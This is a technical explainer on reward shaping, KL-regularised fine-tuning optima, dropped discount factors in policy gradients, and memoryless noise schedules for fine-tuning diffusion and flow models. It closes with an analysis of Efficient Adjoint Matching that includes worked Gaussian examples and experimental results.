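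| Agent | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Treats the limit as an ending and does not know the time left | Always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot get there in time |
| Knows the time left | Heads for the nearest goal if it can reach it, and otherwise stays put |
| Bootstraps when time runs out | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The second and third agents solve different problems, both of them sensible. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gains distance if the episode ends there but causes a fall if it continues. An agent that bootstrapped learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, from training episodes of 200 steps.

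The distinction also determines the final state's potential when time runs out. If the episode truly ends there, that potential must be zero. If the algorithm bootstraps, the state should keep its ordinary potential, because the shaped value function is already lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the Φ(s_T) in the last shaping reward.

### When no other bonus is safe

The flat bonus in the loop example is harmful at 0.3 but harmless at 0.2, because looping is then worth only 0.95. But if the reward for finishing drops from 1 to 0.9, the same bonus makes looping the best plan. A developer who already knows the rewards and transition probabilities can check a particular bonus, but developers often use shaping because nobody has solved the problem yet.

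Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only additive bonus that preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Their proof assumed no knowledge of which transitions are possible. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends the result to cases where some transitions are known to be impossible. It shows that a bonus must be potential-based if it preserves the optimal policies for every reward and for all transition probabilities that respect those restrictions. The proof requires γ below 1, bounded rewards and "distinguishing actions", meaning that if a state can lead to two different next states, different actions must be available that could lead to each.

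Their framework has no finite episodes, so an ending is a state that leads only to itself. If the agent receives no bonus there, γΦ(end) − Φ(end) must be zero, so Φ(end) must be zero, which is the same condition Grześ gives.

### Which changes preserve which policies

When the environment is fixed, more changes to the reward are safe, but which ones depends on what has to stay the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes are safe in each case, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions.

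| What must stay the same | Which changes to the reward are allowed |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The optimal policy under an entropy bonus of fixed weight | Potential-based shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| Every preference between distributions over trajectories | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states, positive scaling, and any change to transitions that the agent can never reach |

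Redistribution means changing the rewards for arriving in different next states while keeping their average the same for each action. It has no effect on text generation, because the chosen token fully determines the next state. Whether a redistribution is harmless depends on the transition probabilities, so one that is harmless in one environment may not be in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can give an action any average reward in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

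The first row allows the widest range of changes, but it preserves only the optimum over all policies. The ranking of suboptimal policies may change, which matters for a model that cannot represent an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, because practical algorithms often miss the global optimum.

The second row applies to the intended objective. An entropy bonus rewards varied behaviour and is, up to a constant, a KL penalty whose reference gives every action the same probability. Using a different reference adds the same logarithmic term to both rewards being compared, so the allowed changes stay the same and still exclude positive scaling.

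### Prompt constants and rescaling under a KL penalty

For whole answers, the optimum itself shows which changes are safe. Let x be the prompt, and add a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to it. Every weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) grows by the factor exp(c(x)/β), and so does Z. The factor cancels, and π* does not change. Conversely, if rewards r_1 and r_2 have the same optimum, taking logarithms gives

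r_1(y) − r_2(y) = β log(Z_1/Z_2)

for every answer that the reference can produce. The right-hand side depends only on the prompt. Constants of this kind are therefore the only safe changes when β and the reference stay fixed. Potential-based shaping of individual tokens agrees with this. With γ = 1 and zero potential for a finished answer, the bonuses add up to −Φ(x).

Adding a constant to each prompt's reward also leaves the best policy unchanged when one model answers many prompts, even if the constant differs between prompts. The constants shift the objective by their average, which the policy can't affect because it doesn't influence which prompts arrive. A developer can therefore subtract each prompt's average reward, as long as that average stays fixed when the policy changes. A per-token bonus can change the best policy because its total depends on the length of the answer.

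Multiplying the reward by a positive number k does move the optimum, because

E_π[k r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) = k ( E_π[r(y)] − (β/k) KL(π, π_ref) ).

The factor k in front doesn't change the best policy, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by k. This is why doubling both rewards moved the optimum in the two-answer example. Multiplying β by k as well restores the original optimum. A method that divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers effectively gives each prompt its own β.

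Human comparisons do not always determine the scale of the reward. In a common model of rater error, raters make more mistakes when two answers have similar rewards, so the error rate indicates how far apart the rewards are. But Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons do not determine the scale. The scale does not affect the optimum without a KL penalty, but with one, two reward models that rank all answers identically can have different optima at the same β.

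### A dropped discount factor

Discounting can also go wrong in the update rule. The exact policy gradient for a discounted objective is

E[ Σ γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Q(s_t, a_t) ].

Many algorithms drop the γ^t at the front of the policy gradient but keep the discounting inside Q. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective function.

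The counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent either continues to the second or ends the episode with no reward. In the second, it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing, and the episode ends. The agent continues with probability σ(θ_1) and collects with probability σ(θ_2), where θ_1 and θ_2 are the policy's parameters and σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The discounted objective is γσ(θ_1)σ(θ_2).

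| | Component for θ_1 | Component for θ_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | γσ′(θ_1)σ(θ_2) | γσ(θ_1)σ′(θ_2) |
| Update without γ^t | γσ′(θ_1)σ(θ_2) | σ(θ_1)σ′(θ_2) |

If the update were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ_2 would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ_1. These derivatives are γσ′(θ_1)σ′(θ_2) and σ′(θ_1)σ′(θ_2), which differ at every setting of the parameters unless γ is 1.

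Suppose the probability of continuing rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the probability of collecting does the same, and then each falls back to 0.25 in the same order. A real objective would return to its starting value, so its gradient would sum to zero along this closed path. With γ = 0.9, the update sums to 0.025, so it is not the gradient of any objective. The flat bonus had the same defect, because it also allowed a gain from going round in a circle.

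The update still finds the best policy in this example, because both components are always positive. In another example from Nota and Thomas, it finds the worst. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is zero, so only immediate rewards count. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. The exact gradient depends only on the first state, so following it raises p. Without γ^t, the second state's immediate rewards count in full and outweigh the first state's by two to one. The update therefore drives p to zero, which gives the lowest possible return with or without discounting.

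Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, and all eight omitted the factor. Only one of the accompanying papers pointed out the omission, and two made false claims about the gradient. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why the algorithms still work well in many applications. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient, with a bias of at most a constant times 1 − γ, so the bias shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1. There is no discrepancy when γ is 1 or when episodes last one step, as in fine-tuning that treats a whole answer as a single action.

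## Bias from the starting noise in diffusion fine-tuning

Even with the right reference, reward and β, a per-step penalty can lead a diffusion or flow model away from the tilted distribution when the final sample depends on the starting noise. Training cannot change the distribution of that noise, so the optimum contains an extra factor. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this error the initial value function bias.

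The starting noise X_0 works much like a language model's prompt, in that each value has its own optimum and fine-tuning cannot make easier values more likely. Developers want a separate optimum for each prompt, but they want the finished images, pooled over all starting points, to follow the tilted distribution. A separate optimum for each starting point does not generally produce that distribution.

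### Where the extra factor comes from

The derivation applies the formula for the tilted distribution to paths:

1. Fix the starting noise at x_0. The best distribution over paths is the reference's, reweighted by the reward of the finished sample: p*(path | x_0) = p_base(path | x_0) exp(r(X_1)/β) / Z(x_0).
2. By Kappen's formula for the value function, Z(x_0) equals exp(−V(x_0, 0)).
3. Multiply by the fixed distribution of the starting noise and keep only the two ends of each path. This gives p*(x_0, x_1) = p_base(x_0, x_1) exp(r(x_1)/β + V(x_0, 0)).
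4. Average over the starting noise:

p*(x_1) = p_base(x_1) exp(r(x_1)/β) × E_base[ exp(V(X_0, 0)) | X_1 = x_1 ].

Without the last factor, this would be the tilted distribution up to a constant. The factor is harmless if it is the same for every finished sample. Otherwise, it lowers the probability of samples that come from promising starting noise, where the expected future cost V is low. The intended optimum would make such starting noise more common, but training cannot do that.

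### The correlated Gaussian example

Suppose X_0 and X_1 are both standard normal under the reference model, with correlation ρ, and r(X_1)/β = aX_1. The tilted distribution is then normal with mean a and variance 1.

Given X_0 = x_0, the reference produces a normal X_1 with mean ρx_0 and variance 1 − ρ². Tilting this by exp(aX_1) adds a(1 − ρ²) to the mean without changing the variance. Because X_0 still has mean zero, the finished samples have mean a(1 − ρ²) and variance 1. With a = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the mean is 0.36 instead of 1. With ρ = 1, the starting noise determines the sample, so training has no effect.

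The penalty is too strong here. Shifting the mean of the finished samples by m produces a divergence of m²/2 between final distributions but m²/(2(1 − ρ²)) between paths, which is 2.78 times as much at ρ = 0.8. Dividing β by 2.78 would fix this example, but the right adjustment depends on the reward. If r(X_1)/β is −X_1²/2 instead, the intended variance is 0.5 and the biased optimum has a variance of 0.61. Dividing β by only 1.52 would correct this.

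The bias can make training too aggressive as well as too cautious. Suppose β = 1 and there are two equally likely starting points. The first always leads to a reward of 0. The second leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and to −10 otherwise. The high-reward sample appears 5% of the time under the reference, 21% under the tilted distribution, and 50% under the biased optimum. The biased rate is so high because fine-tuning cannot make the second starting point less likely, so it has to turn nearly all of that point's samples into the high-reward one. If the reward of 1 were a reward model's mistake, the bias would more than double the rate of this bad output compared with the tilted distribution.

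### Learning a starting distribution

One fix is to let training change the starting noise distribution too. The right distribution is the original one multiplied by exp(−V(x_0, 0)) and normalised, which cancels the extra factor in step 3. In the Gaussian example, this gives X_0 a mean of aρ. The finished samples then have the intended mean, ρ × aρ + a(1 − ρ²) = a. With a = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the new starting distribution contributes 0.64 of this mean and the control contributes 0.36.

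According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, Uehara and co-authors noticed the same bias and took this approach in 2024. Their method learns a value function, solves two control problems and trains a second generative model to produce the starting noise. Anyone who uses the fine-tuned model also needs the second model, because starting from standard normal noise would bring the mean in the example back to 0.36.

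*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimum at every time as the reference distribution at that time multiplied by exp(value/β). The value here is an expected reward, so its sign is the opposite of V's. At the noise end, this formula gives the tilted starting distribution. A method that always starts from a standard normal can satisfy it only if every starting point has the same value.

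### The memoryless condition

The second repair makes V(x_0, 0) the same for every x_0, so that it cancels. This holds if X_0 and X_1 are independent under the reference process, because the starting noise then carries no information about the reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process memoryless.

A developer can arrange this without retraining the reference model. Flow and diffusion models learn to reproduce the distributions of a mixture α_t X_1 + ν_t X_0, in which the data and the noise are independent. The weight α_t rises from 0 to 1 and ν_t falls from 1 to 0. (The paper writes β_t for ν_t.) The same trained model can follow any process in the family

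dX_t = [ (α′_t/α_t) X_t + (σ(t)²/2 + η_t) s(X_t, t) ] dt + σ(t) dW_t,

where η_t = ν_t(ν_t α′_t/α_t − ν′_t), a prime marks a time derivative, and s is the score, the gradient of the log density at time t. The choice of σ leaves the distribution at each moment unchanged, but it determines how strongly the finished sample depends on the starting noise.

**Proposition 1.** A process in this family is memoryless if and only if σ(t)² = 2η_t + χ(t), where χ is a function such that, for every t in (0, 1],

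lim_{t′→0⁺} α_{t′} exp( −∫_{t′}^{t} χ(s)/(2ν_s²) ds ) = 0.

Substituting the definition of η_t gives a simpler test. The integral of σ(s)² from 0 to t has to be infinite, however small t is. The process has to add an unlimited amount of noise just after the start, so no schedule with a finite maximum is exactly memoryless. (At t = 1, the integral in the proposition can diverge for a different reason, because ν_1 is zero. Checking earlier times is enough, since a process that has become independent of its start stays independent of it.)

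Many schedules pass this test. The simplest has χ = 0, which gives σ(t) = √(2η_t), and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call only this one "the memoryless noise schedule". For the common choice α_t = t and ν_t = 1 − t, it is √(2(1 − t)/t), which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. For diffusion models, sampling with this schedule is the continuous-time limit of DDPM, an early sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Newer diffusion samplers and flow models usually set σ to zero.

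### One schedule that allows any sampler

Training with memoryless noise guarantees the right distribution if the developer also samples with that noise. Most developers would rather sample without noise after training because it takes fewer steps, but getting the right distribution that way requires more than independence between the starting noise and the final sample.

**Theorem 1.** Within the same family, suppose fine-tuning solves the control problem with no running cost and a terminal cost of −r/β. It must then use σ(t) = √(2η_t) for the fine-tuned model to produce the tilted distribution under arbitrary noise schedules.

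With this schedule, the best control is √(2η_t) (s* − s), where s* is the score of a model of the tilted data. We can therefore solve for s* from the control and insert it into the equation above to get the correct process for any σ.

When the process runs backwards, from data to noise, its drift contains the score with coefficient σ²/2 − η_t. This coefficient is zero only for this schedule, σ² = 2η_t, and the reversed process then corrupts every sample in the same way, whatever the rest of the data look like. Reweighting finished samples and then corrupting them therefore gives the same distribution of paths as reweighting whole paths. With any other schedule, the corruption depends on the original data distribution, so the half-finished samples of the optimal process do not match those of a model of the tilted data.

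The Gaussian example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the data are standard normal, α_t = t, a = 1 and training is perfect. A constant σ gives ρ = exp(−πσ²/4). The last column shows the result of converting the trained drift to a velocity with the standard formula and sampling without noise. The intended mean is 1, and the variance is 1 in every case.

| Training noise | ρ | Mean, sampled with training noise | Mean, sampled without noise |
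|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.533 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| σ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.37 |
| σ² = η_t | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| σ² = 2η_t | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A constant σ of 2 almost removes the bias if the developer samples with noise, but most of that improvement is lost with noise-free sampling. The schedule σ² = η_t is exactly memoryless, but noise-free sampling still overshoots by a third. An evaluator therefore needs to know which sampler a claimed optimum applies to.

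### What the experiments found

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrate the theorem with plots of a one-dimensional flow model before and after fine-tuning. Constant noise leads to biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule leads to the tilted distribution. In one dimension, they can compare the results with the correct density, which nobody can compute for images.

They also fine-tuned a text-to-image model towards ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference, once with the memoryless noise schedule and once with a constant σ of 1. When they sampled each model with its own training noise, the memoryless model scored 0.882 and the constant-noise model scored 0.009. The base model scored −1.384 with memoryless noise. The constant-noise model kept more variety, with a diversity score of 41.3 against 34.5 for the memoryless model.

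This fits the theory, in which constant noise usually makes the penalty too large. But the comparison covers only one reward multiplier, and neither score measures the distance from the tilted distribution. A slower optimiser could have produced the same pattern. The noise-free results for the constant schedule are even less reliable, because four of the five printed scores match those of a memoryless run with a smaller reward multiplier, including the standard errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

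### Implementing an infinite schedule

A computer cannot use an infinite σ. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues split the path into 40 steps of size h = 0.025 and use

σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t + h)/(t + h) ).

The offset in the denominator reduces σ at time zero from infinity to about 9.1. The process is then nearly, but not exactly, memoryless. If the 1/t term in the drift gets the same offset, the first step multiplies the starting noise by −0.05 and adds fresh noise with variance 2.05. The correlation with the starting noise then has a magnitude of about 0.035, and later steps cannot increase it.

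The offset in the numerator is meant to speed up fine-tuning. Under the exact schedule, σ shrinks to almost nothing near the end, which leaves the control little room to change the sample. The researchers acknowledge that this schedule is correct in theory, but they found that slightly more noise made fine-tuning substantially faster. In the last step, the offsets nearly double the noise variance, from 0.051 to 0.1 per unit of time. This departs from the one schedule that Theorem 1 allows, and the researchers do not report how far it moves the optimum.

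The large early noise also requires small steps. With 10 steps, the base model's ImageReward score was −2.279 with memoryless noise and −1.386 without it, although the two would match in continuous time. With 40 steps, the scores were −1.384 and −0.920, and they agreed only at 100 steps, at −0.881. Training with 40 steps therefore measures the penalty relative to a somewhat worse model than the one the developer started with. Noise-free sampling avoids the poor image quality at few steps but does not change the reference model that training used.

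### Later schedules and what they give up

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) still use the exact schedule in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, where they fine-tune image models to match the models' training data more closely. They train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and use its log-odds as the reward. With a perfect classifier, this reward is the log of the data density over the model density, so at β = 1 the tilted distribution is the data distribution.

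They would prefer to penalise the divergence between finished samples, but flow models do not give reliable densities for those samples, so they penalise the divergence between paths and rely on the memoryless schedule to keep the same final optimum. A bias would defeat the purpose of their method. If the model produced a standard normal and the data had mean 1 and the same variance, a perfect classifier would give the reward X_1 − ½. With ρ = 0.8, the biased optimum would close only 36% of the gap between the two means. In their experiments, the method lowered FID, a standard distance between generated and real images, from 9.38 to 2.62 for one model. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it does not isolate the schedule's contribution.

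Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, use less noise. They fine-tune models of physical fields, such as pressure or sound waves, to obey the governing equations. Strong noise can push these fields far from anything realistic, so they train with

σ(t)² = (1 − κ) 2η_t, where 0 ≤ κ < 1.

The noise in this schedule is still infinite at time zero, but κ reduces it at all other times. They present the schedule as a new family that stays memoryless, and it passes the test in Proposition 1, which already allowed for it. In one experiment with sound waves, their method reduced violations of the wave equation from 15 to 4.3 times the level in a clean reference set, and brought the fields closer to that set.

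Tauberschmidt and colleagues sample without noise for all their reported results, but Theorem 1 covers noise-free sampling only when κ = 0. In the Gaussian example, noise-free sampling gives a mean of 2a/(2 − κ), which is the 1.33 in the table when κ = 0.5. The fine-tuned model moves further from the reference than the stated reward multiplier implies. This need not make the physical fields worse, and the researchers treat the multiplier as a setting to vary. But their results do not come from the exact tilted distribution, which they could restore, up to discretisation error, by sampling with the training noise. In some experiments, they also deliberately change the target by adding a running cost that keeps the inferred physical parameters close to the base model's.

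Guo and colleagues remove the noise, partly to avoid its very large early values. The control in the equations above is multiplied by σ, so it disappears when σ is zero. Their method can still change the model because it adds the control directly to the velocity. But the strength of the penalty no longer has a fixed meaning. In the Gaussian example, with a quadratic penalty of unit weight, the finished samples have mean π/2 ≈ 1.57 instead of the correct 1. A different weight would correct the mean for this reward, but a developer would have to find that weight without knowing the correct answer.

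## Replacing the pretrained dynamics with a linear process

The memoryless schedule gives the right optimum but makes training slow. Adjoint Matching, the training method that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues built on it, spends most of its computation simulating the pretrained model's dynamics forwards and then backwards. Shin and colleagues replace those dynamics with a linear process that needs no neural network, correct the terminal cost to match, and prove that the optimum stays the same. Their method, Efficient Adjoint Matching, made training up to four times faster. However, the proof applies to an idealised control problem, and the training code departs from that problem in ways that can change the optimum.

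### What makes Adjoint Matching expensive

The best control is −σ times the gradient of the value function. Adjoint Matching estimates this gradient along one trajectory at a time. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Simulate the current model with memoryless noise and store the whole trajectory.
2. Compute the gradient of the terminal cost, −∇r/β, at the finished sample.
3. Carry this gradient back along the trajectory by solving da/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa from t = 1 to t = 0. The result, the adjoint state a(t), estimates how much the final cost would change if the state at time t moved slightly.
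4. Adjust the network so that its control at each stored state comes closer to −σ(t)a(t).

The first step is slow because strong noise requires many small steps, usually 40. The third is even slower because each backward step has to differentiate through the pretrained network, which is part of the drift b.

### Three conditions on the new drift

Both computational demands come from the drift, so Shin and colleagues look for a less demanding one. They keep the noise coefficient, σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t), because no correction exists for changing it. The new drift has to satisfy three conditions.

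| Condition | What it saves |
|---|---|
| The drift is linear: b(x, t) = D(t)x | ∇b is a known number, so the adjoint state has a formula |
| The process is memoryless | Training can draw an intermediate state from the finished sample alone |
| Given X_1, the state X_t is Gaussian with mean tX_1 and variance (1 − t)², as in pretraining | Drawing that state only means mixing the finished sample with fresh noise |

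The simplest linear drift is zero. *Adjoint Sampling* (2025) uses it for a different task, drawing samples from a density known only up to a constant. With zero drift, the adjoint state is the same at every time, so nothing has to be simulated backwards. A zero drift would fail here because the memoryless schedule adds an infinite amount of noise near t = 0. Without a drift to pull the states back, the final samples would have infinite variance.

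Shin and colleagues prove that a drift meets all three conditions if and only if

D(t) = (2Ct² − 1) / (t N(t)), where N(t) = 2Ct² − 2t + 1 and C > ½.

They derive this by turning the third condition into a differential equation, whose solution has one free constant, C. The new reference is the process that a perfect model would follow if every image were Gaussian noise with variance 2C − 1. With memoryless noise, a perfect model of any dataset has the drift x/t + σ² × score. This drift is linear in x only if the score is linear, which means the data are Gaussian, and it has no constant term only if the Gaussian is centred on zero. If the data have variance 2C − 1, the state at time t has variance t²(2C − 1) + (1 − t)², which equals N(t), and its score is −x/N(t). Substituting this score into the drift gives D(t). Shin and colleagues use C = 0.51, which corresponds to a data variance of 0.02.

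The adjoint state becomes

a(t) = ((2C − 1)t / N(t)) ∇g(X_1).

Each training iteration now generates a finished sample in 10 steps without noise, mixes it with fresh noise to get X_t, multiplies one gradient by a known number, and updates the network. The mixing reproduces the distribution of the controlled process exactly only at the optimum. Fine-tuning still starts from the pretrained model, because Shin and colleagues define the initial control as the push that turns the linear process into the pretrained one.

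### The corrected terminal cost

Left alone, the linear process produces Gaussian noise, so the terminal cost has to include the log ratio of the two final densities. Write p_lin for the final density of the linear process and p_ref for that of the pretrained model. Then

g(x) = log p_lin(x) − log p_ref(x) − r(x)/β,

and its gradient is

∇g(x) = −x/(2C − 1) − ∇log p_ref(x) − ∇r(x)/β.

*Adjoint Sampling* has a correction of the same form. According to *Hard-Constrained Sampling on Embedded Riemannian Manifolds via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridges* (2026), the terminal cost in *Adjoint Sampling* is the log of the ratio of the base density to the target density.

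A one-dimensional example shows how much the correction matters. Suppose the pretrained model produces a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, written N(2, 1), and r(x)/β = x. The intended optimum is then N(3, 1). With C = 0.51, the linear process ends in N(0, 0.02), whose log density has gradient −50x.

| Reference and cost | ∇g(x) | Distribution of finished samples at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
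| Pretrained, reward only | −1 | N(3, 1) |
| Linear, corrected | −49x − 3 | N(3, 1) |
| Linear, reward only | −1 | N(0.02, 0.02) |
| Linear, correction with the wrong sign | 49x + 1 | N(−0.01, 0.01) |

As a check on the second row, subtracting ∇g from the gradient of the linear process's log density gives −50x + 49x + 3 = 3 − x, the gradient of the log density of N(3, 1). Without the correction, the training target is a narrow spike near zero that is almost unrelated to the original data.

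At the optimum, the original and corrected problems both total −2.5, but the control term is much larger in the corrected problem. With the pretrained reference, the control term contributes 0.5 and the reward term contributes −3. With the linear reference, the control term contributes 247.5, the correction contributes −247.0 and the reward term again contributes −3.

The only part of the correction that has to be estimated is the pretrained model's score, ∇log p_ref. A consistent error in this estimate has the same effect as an extra reward. If the estimate were too high by 0.1 everywhere, the optimum would move to N(3.1, 1).

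### Why both problems have the same optimum

Shin and colleagues prove in four steps that the two optimal path measures coincide, which is stronger than showing that the finished samples have the same distribution.

1. **Ends of the path.** For either reference, the best path measure is the reference reweighted by exp(−g(X_1)). This weight does not involve the starting noise, so the two ends stay independent. The finished sample has a density proportional to the final density of the reference times exp(−g). For the pretrained reference, this is p_ref exp(r/β). For the linear one, p_lin cancels and leaves the same expression. Both problems therefore end in the tilted distribution, p*.
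2. **Single moments.** The reweighting leaves the distribution of X_t given both ends unchanged. Because the ends are independent, averaging over the starting noise gives the original noising rule in both problems. The state at time t is therefore a sample from p* mixed with noise, and its density p*_t is the same for both.
3. **Drifts.** For a reference with drift b and density p_t at time t, the drift under the best control is

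   b(x, t) − σ² ∇log p_t(x) + σ² ∇log p*_t(x).

   The last term is the same in both problems by step 2. For the pretrained reference, b is x/t + σ² ∇log p_t, so the first two terms leave x/t. For the linear reference, they are

   (2Ct² − 1)x/(tN(t)) + 2(1 − t)x/(tN(t)) = x/t,

   because the numerators add up to N(t)x. The pretrained network drops out of the one and C drops out of the other.
4. **Whole paths.** The two optimal processes have the same starting distribution, noise coefficient and drift. If the equation has a unique solution in law, they have the same path measure.

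The third step is necessary because two processes can have the same distribution at each moment but different distributions over whole trajectories, as deterministic and noisy samplers do.

The leftover x/t is the negative of the noising process's drift. Both references share that noising process, which allows a shorter argument. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, for the pretrained reference, reweighting the finished samples does not change the distribution of paths leading to each one. The linear process has the same distribution of paths to each sample, so giving both references the same final distribution makes them identical.

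This also gives a stronger result than the theorem. If two references differ only in their final densities, the ratio of their path probabilities equals the ratio of those densities, which the correction contains. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two control problems therefore have equal total costs for every controlled process, as with single answers, so they share an optimum in every model class. But the training method solves a regression problem rather than descending that total cost directly. Its updates differ from those of Adjoint Matching, and Shin and colleagues caution that a model of limited capacity may train differently under the two methods.

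### What the change saved

Shin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to increase PickScore at 512 × 512 resolution. They trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights, for one pass over the Pick-a-Pic prompts on four A100 GPUs. Both methods used a reward multiplier of 2,000. They then generated images for DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, using 10 sampling steps. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 20.34.

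| Method | Steps per training sample | GPU-hours | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | 40, with noise | 64 | 23.00 |
| Adjoint Matching | 10, with noise | 80 | 23.03 |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching | 10, without noise | 16 | 23.16 |

The middle row shows that the shorter simulation alone does not explain the whole saving. Giving Adjoint Matching only 10 steps made it slower overall, because coarse steps degrade both the samples and the adjoint states computed along them. The linear reference avoids this problem because it needs only the finished sample, which a noise-free sampler can produce well in a few steps.

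Per iteration, generating samples took 4.5 seconds instead of 16.7. Computing adjoint states took 0.4 seconds instead of 34.7, and the peak memory of that phase fell from 73.6 GB to 1.6 GB. Together, the two phases became about ten times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because both methods also must differentiate the reward and update the network. Peak memory while generating samples barely changed, at 27.2 GB against 27.4 GB.

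The compute saving carried over to two other image models without retuning C. Training took 9 GPU-hours instead of 36 on SANA 1.0 and 30 instead of 120 on SANA 1.5, which produces larger images. The new method also gave slightly higher PickScores on both, by 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

These scores are compatible with a shared optimum but are weak evidence for it, because runs with different optima can also have similar scores. Shin and colleagues also tried a multiplier of 4,000, which certainly has a different optimum, and its final performance was comparable to that of 2,000.

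The earlier ablation on SANA 1.0, in which PickScore barely rose without the correction, is a more direct test. The full results for random noise in the estimated score were:

| Noise relative to the score | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 23.30 | 23.43 | 23.31 | 23.05 | 22.85 |

The result at 0.05 is higher than with no noise. Noise may help a little as a regulariser, but ordinary variation between runs is a more likely explanation. If so, that variation is larger than the PickScore gap between the two methods on either SANA model.

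### Where the practical method departs from the theorem

The cancellation in step 3 depends on the usual assumption of a perfect pretrained model, because it requires the network's velocity to match the true score at every time. With an imperfect network, the two methods have different targets. Adjoint Matching tilts the distribution that the noisy simulation of the pretrained model produces, while its replacement tilts the distribution that the estimated score implies, and neither of these distributions is necessarily closer to the data.

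**The estimated score.** The correction needs the score at the finished sample, where t = 1, but the standard formula has no value there. At an earlier time t, it gives

score = (t v(x, t) − x) / (1 − t),

where v is the pretrained velocity. Shin and colleagues compared three ways of using the pretrained network on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Estimator | PickScore |
|---|---|
| "Exact": add a trace of noise to the finished sample and apply the formula near t = 1 | 21.78 |
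| Differentiate a bound on the log-likelihood (ELBO) | 21.54 |
| Reuse the state X_t that training has already drawn, at whatever t it has | 23.16 |

The estimator with the best theoretical claim scored well below the one with an acknowledged bias. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained velocity being least reliable near t = 1, where the formula also divides by 1 − t. At t = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the velocity becomes an error of 0.99 in the score, which is as large as the entire reward gradient in the Gaussian example. The likelihood-based estimator averages over only a few random draws per image, which makes the training target noisy. Both alternatives often produced visibly corrupted images even though they raised PickScore. The "exact" formula is therefore exact only for a perfect network, and the result does not show that the reused state gives the right target.

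The reused estimate is biased because it leaves out a factor of t. For data noised in this way, the score of the clean sample, averaged over the clean samples that could have led to X_t, is t times the score at X_t. The pretrained model is therefore not a fixed point of the update, even when the reward is zero. Shin and colleagues' expansion of the training target shows the same discrepancy. If the samples come from the pretrained model, two terms of the expansion average to the pretrained velocity, as they should, but a third term, −(1 − t)(2C − 1)ε/N(t), where ε is the fresh noise, has a nonzero average given X_t.

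In the Gaussian example with no reward, the intended result is the original N(2, 1). With perfect regression and noise-free sampling, the fixed point is instead N(2, 0.5) when C = 0.51, and the variance falls to about 0.1 when C = 1. Multiplying the estimate by t would make the pretrained model a fixed point again when there is no reward. The example suggests a loss of variety in generated images, although images are not one-dimensional Gaussians and one pass over the prompts may end long before training reaches a fixed point. None of the five measures that Shin and colleagues report would detect such a loss, because all five score individual images for appeal or for agreement with the prompt.

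The same term helps explain why C matters in practice, even though, by the theorem, every C above ½ gives the same optimum. In the experiments, PickScore was 22.53 at C = 0.501, 23.16 at 0.51 and 21.97 at 1. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop at large C to the noise term dominating the target and destabilising training. At small C, the target gives little weight to the pretrained velocity, which keeps the model close to where it started.

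**Separately tuned rewards.** In another experiment, the reward combined PickScore with HPSv2.1, a second model of human preference, and a score for visual appeal called Aesthetics. The researchers tuned the multipliers for each method separately, so the two runs had different intended optima. Multiplying out the overall scale and the individual weights gives:

| | Multiplier, Adjoint Matching | Multiplier, efficient version | Score, Adjoint Matching | Score, efficient version |
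|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1,000 | 2,000 | 23.06 | 22.93 |
| HPSv2.1 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| Aesthetics | 1,300 | 1,040 | 6.21 | 6.56 |

Every score moved in the opposite direction to its multiplier, which cannot happen between two exact optima. For two tilted distributions with the same reference, multiply the change in each multiplier by the change in the corresponding average reward, then add the products. The total equals the sum of the KL divergences between the distributions in both directions, so it cannot be negative. Here all three products are negative. Unless evaluation noise accounts for the differences, at least one run was not at its optimum, which would be unsurprising after such short training. The comparison shows which tuned recipe scored better on each measure, but it cannot test the theorem.

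### Whether rescaling the reward over time moves the optimum

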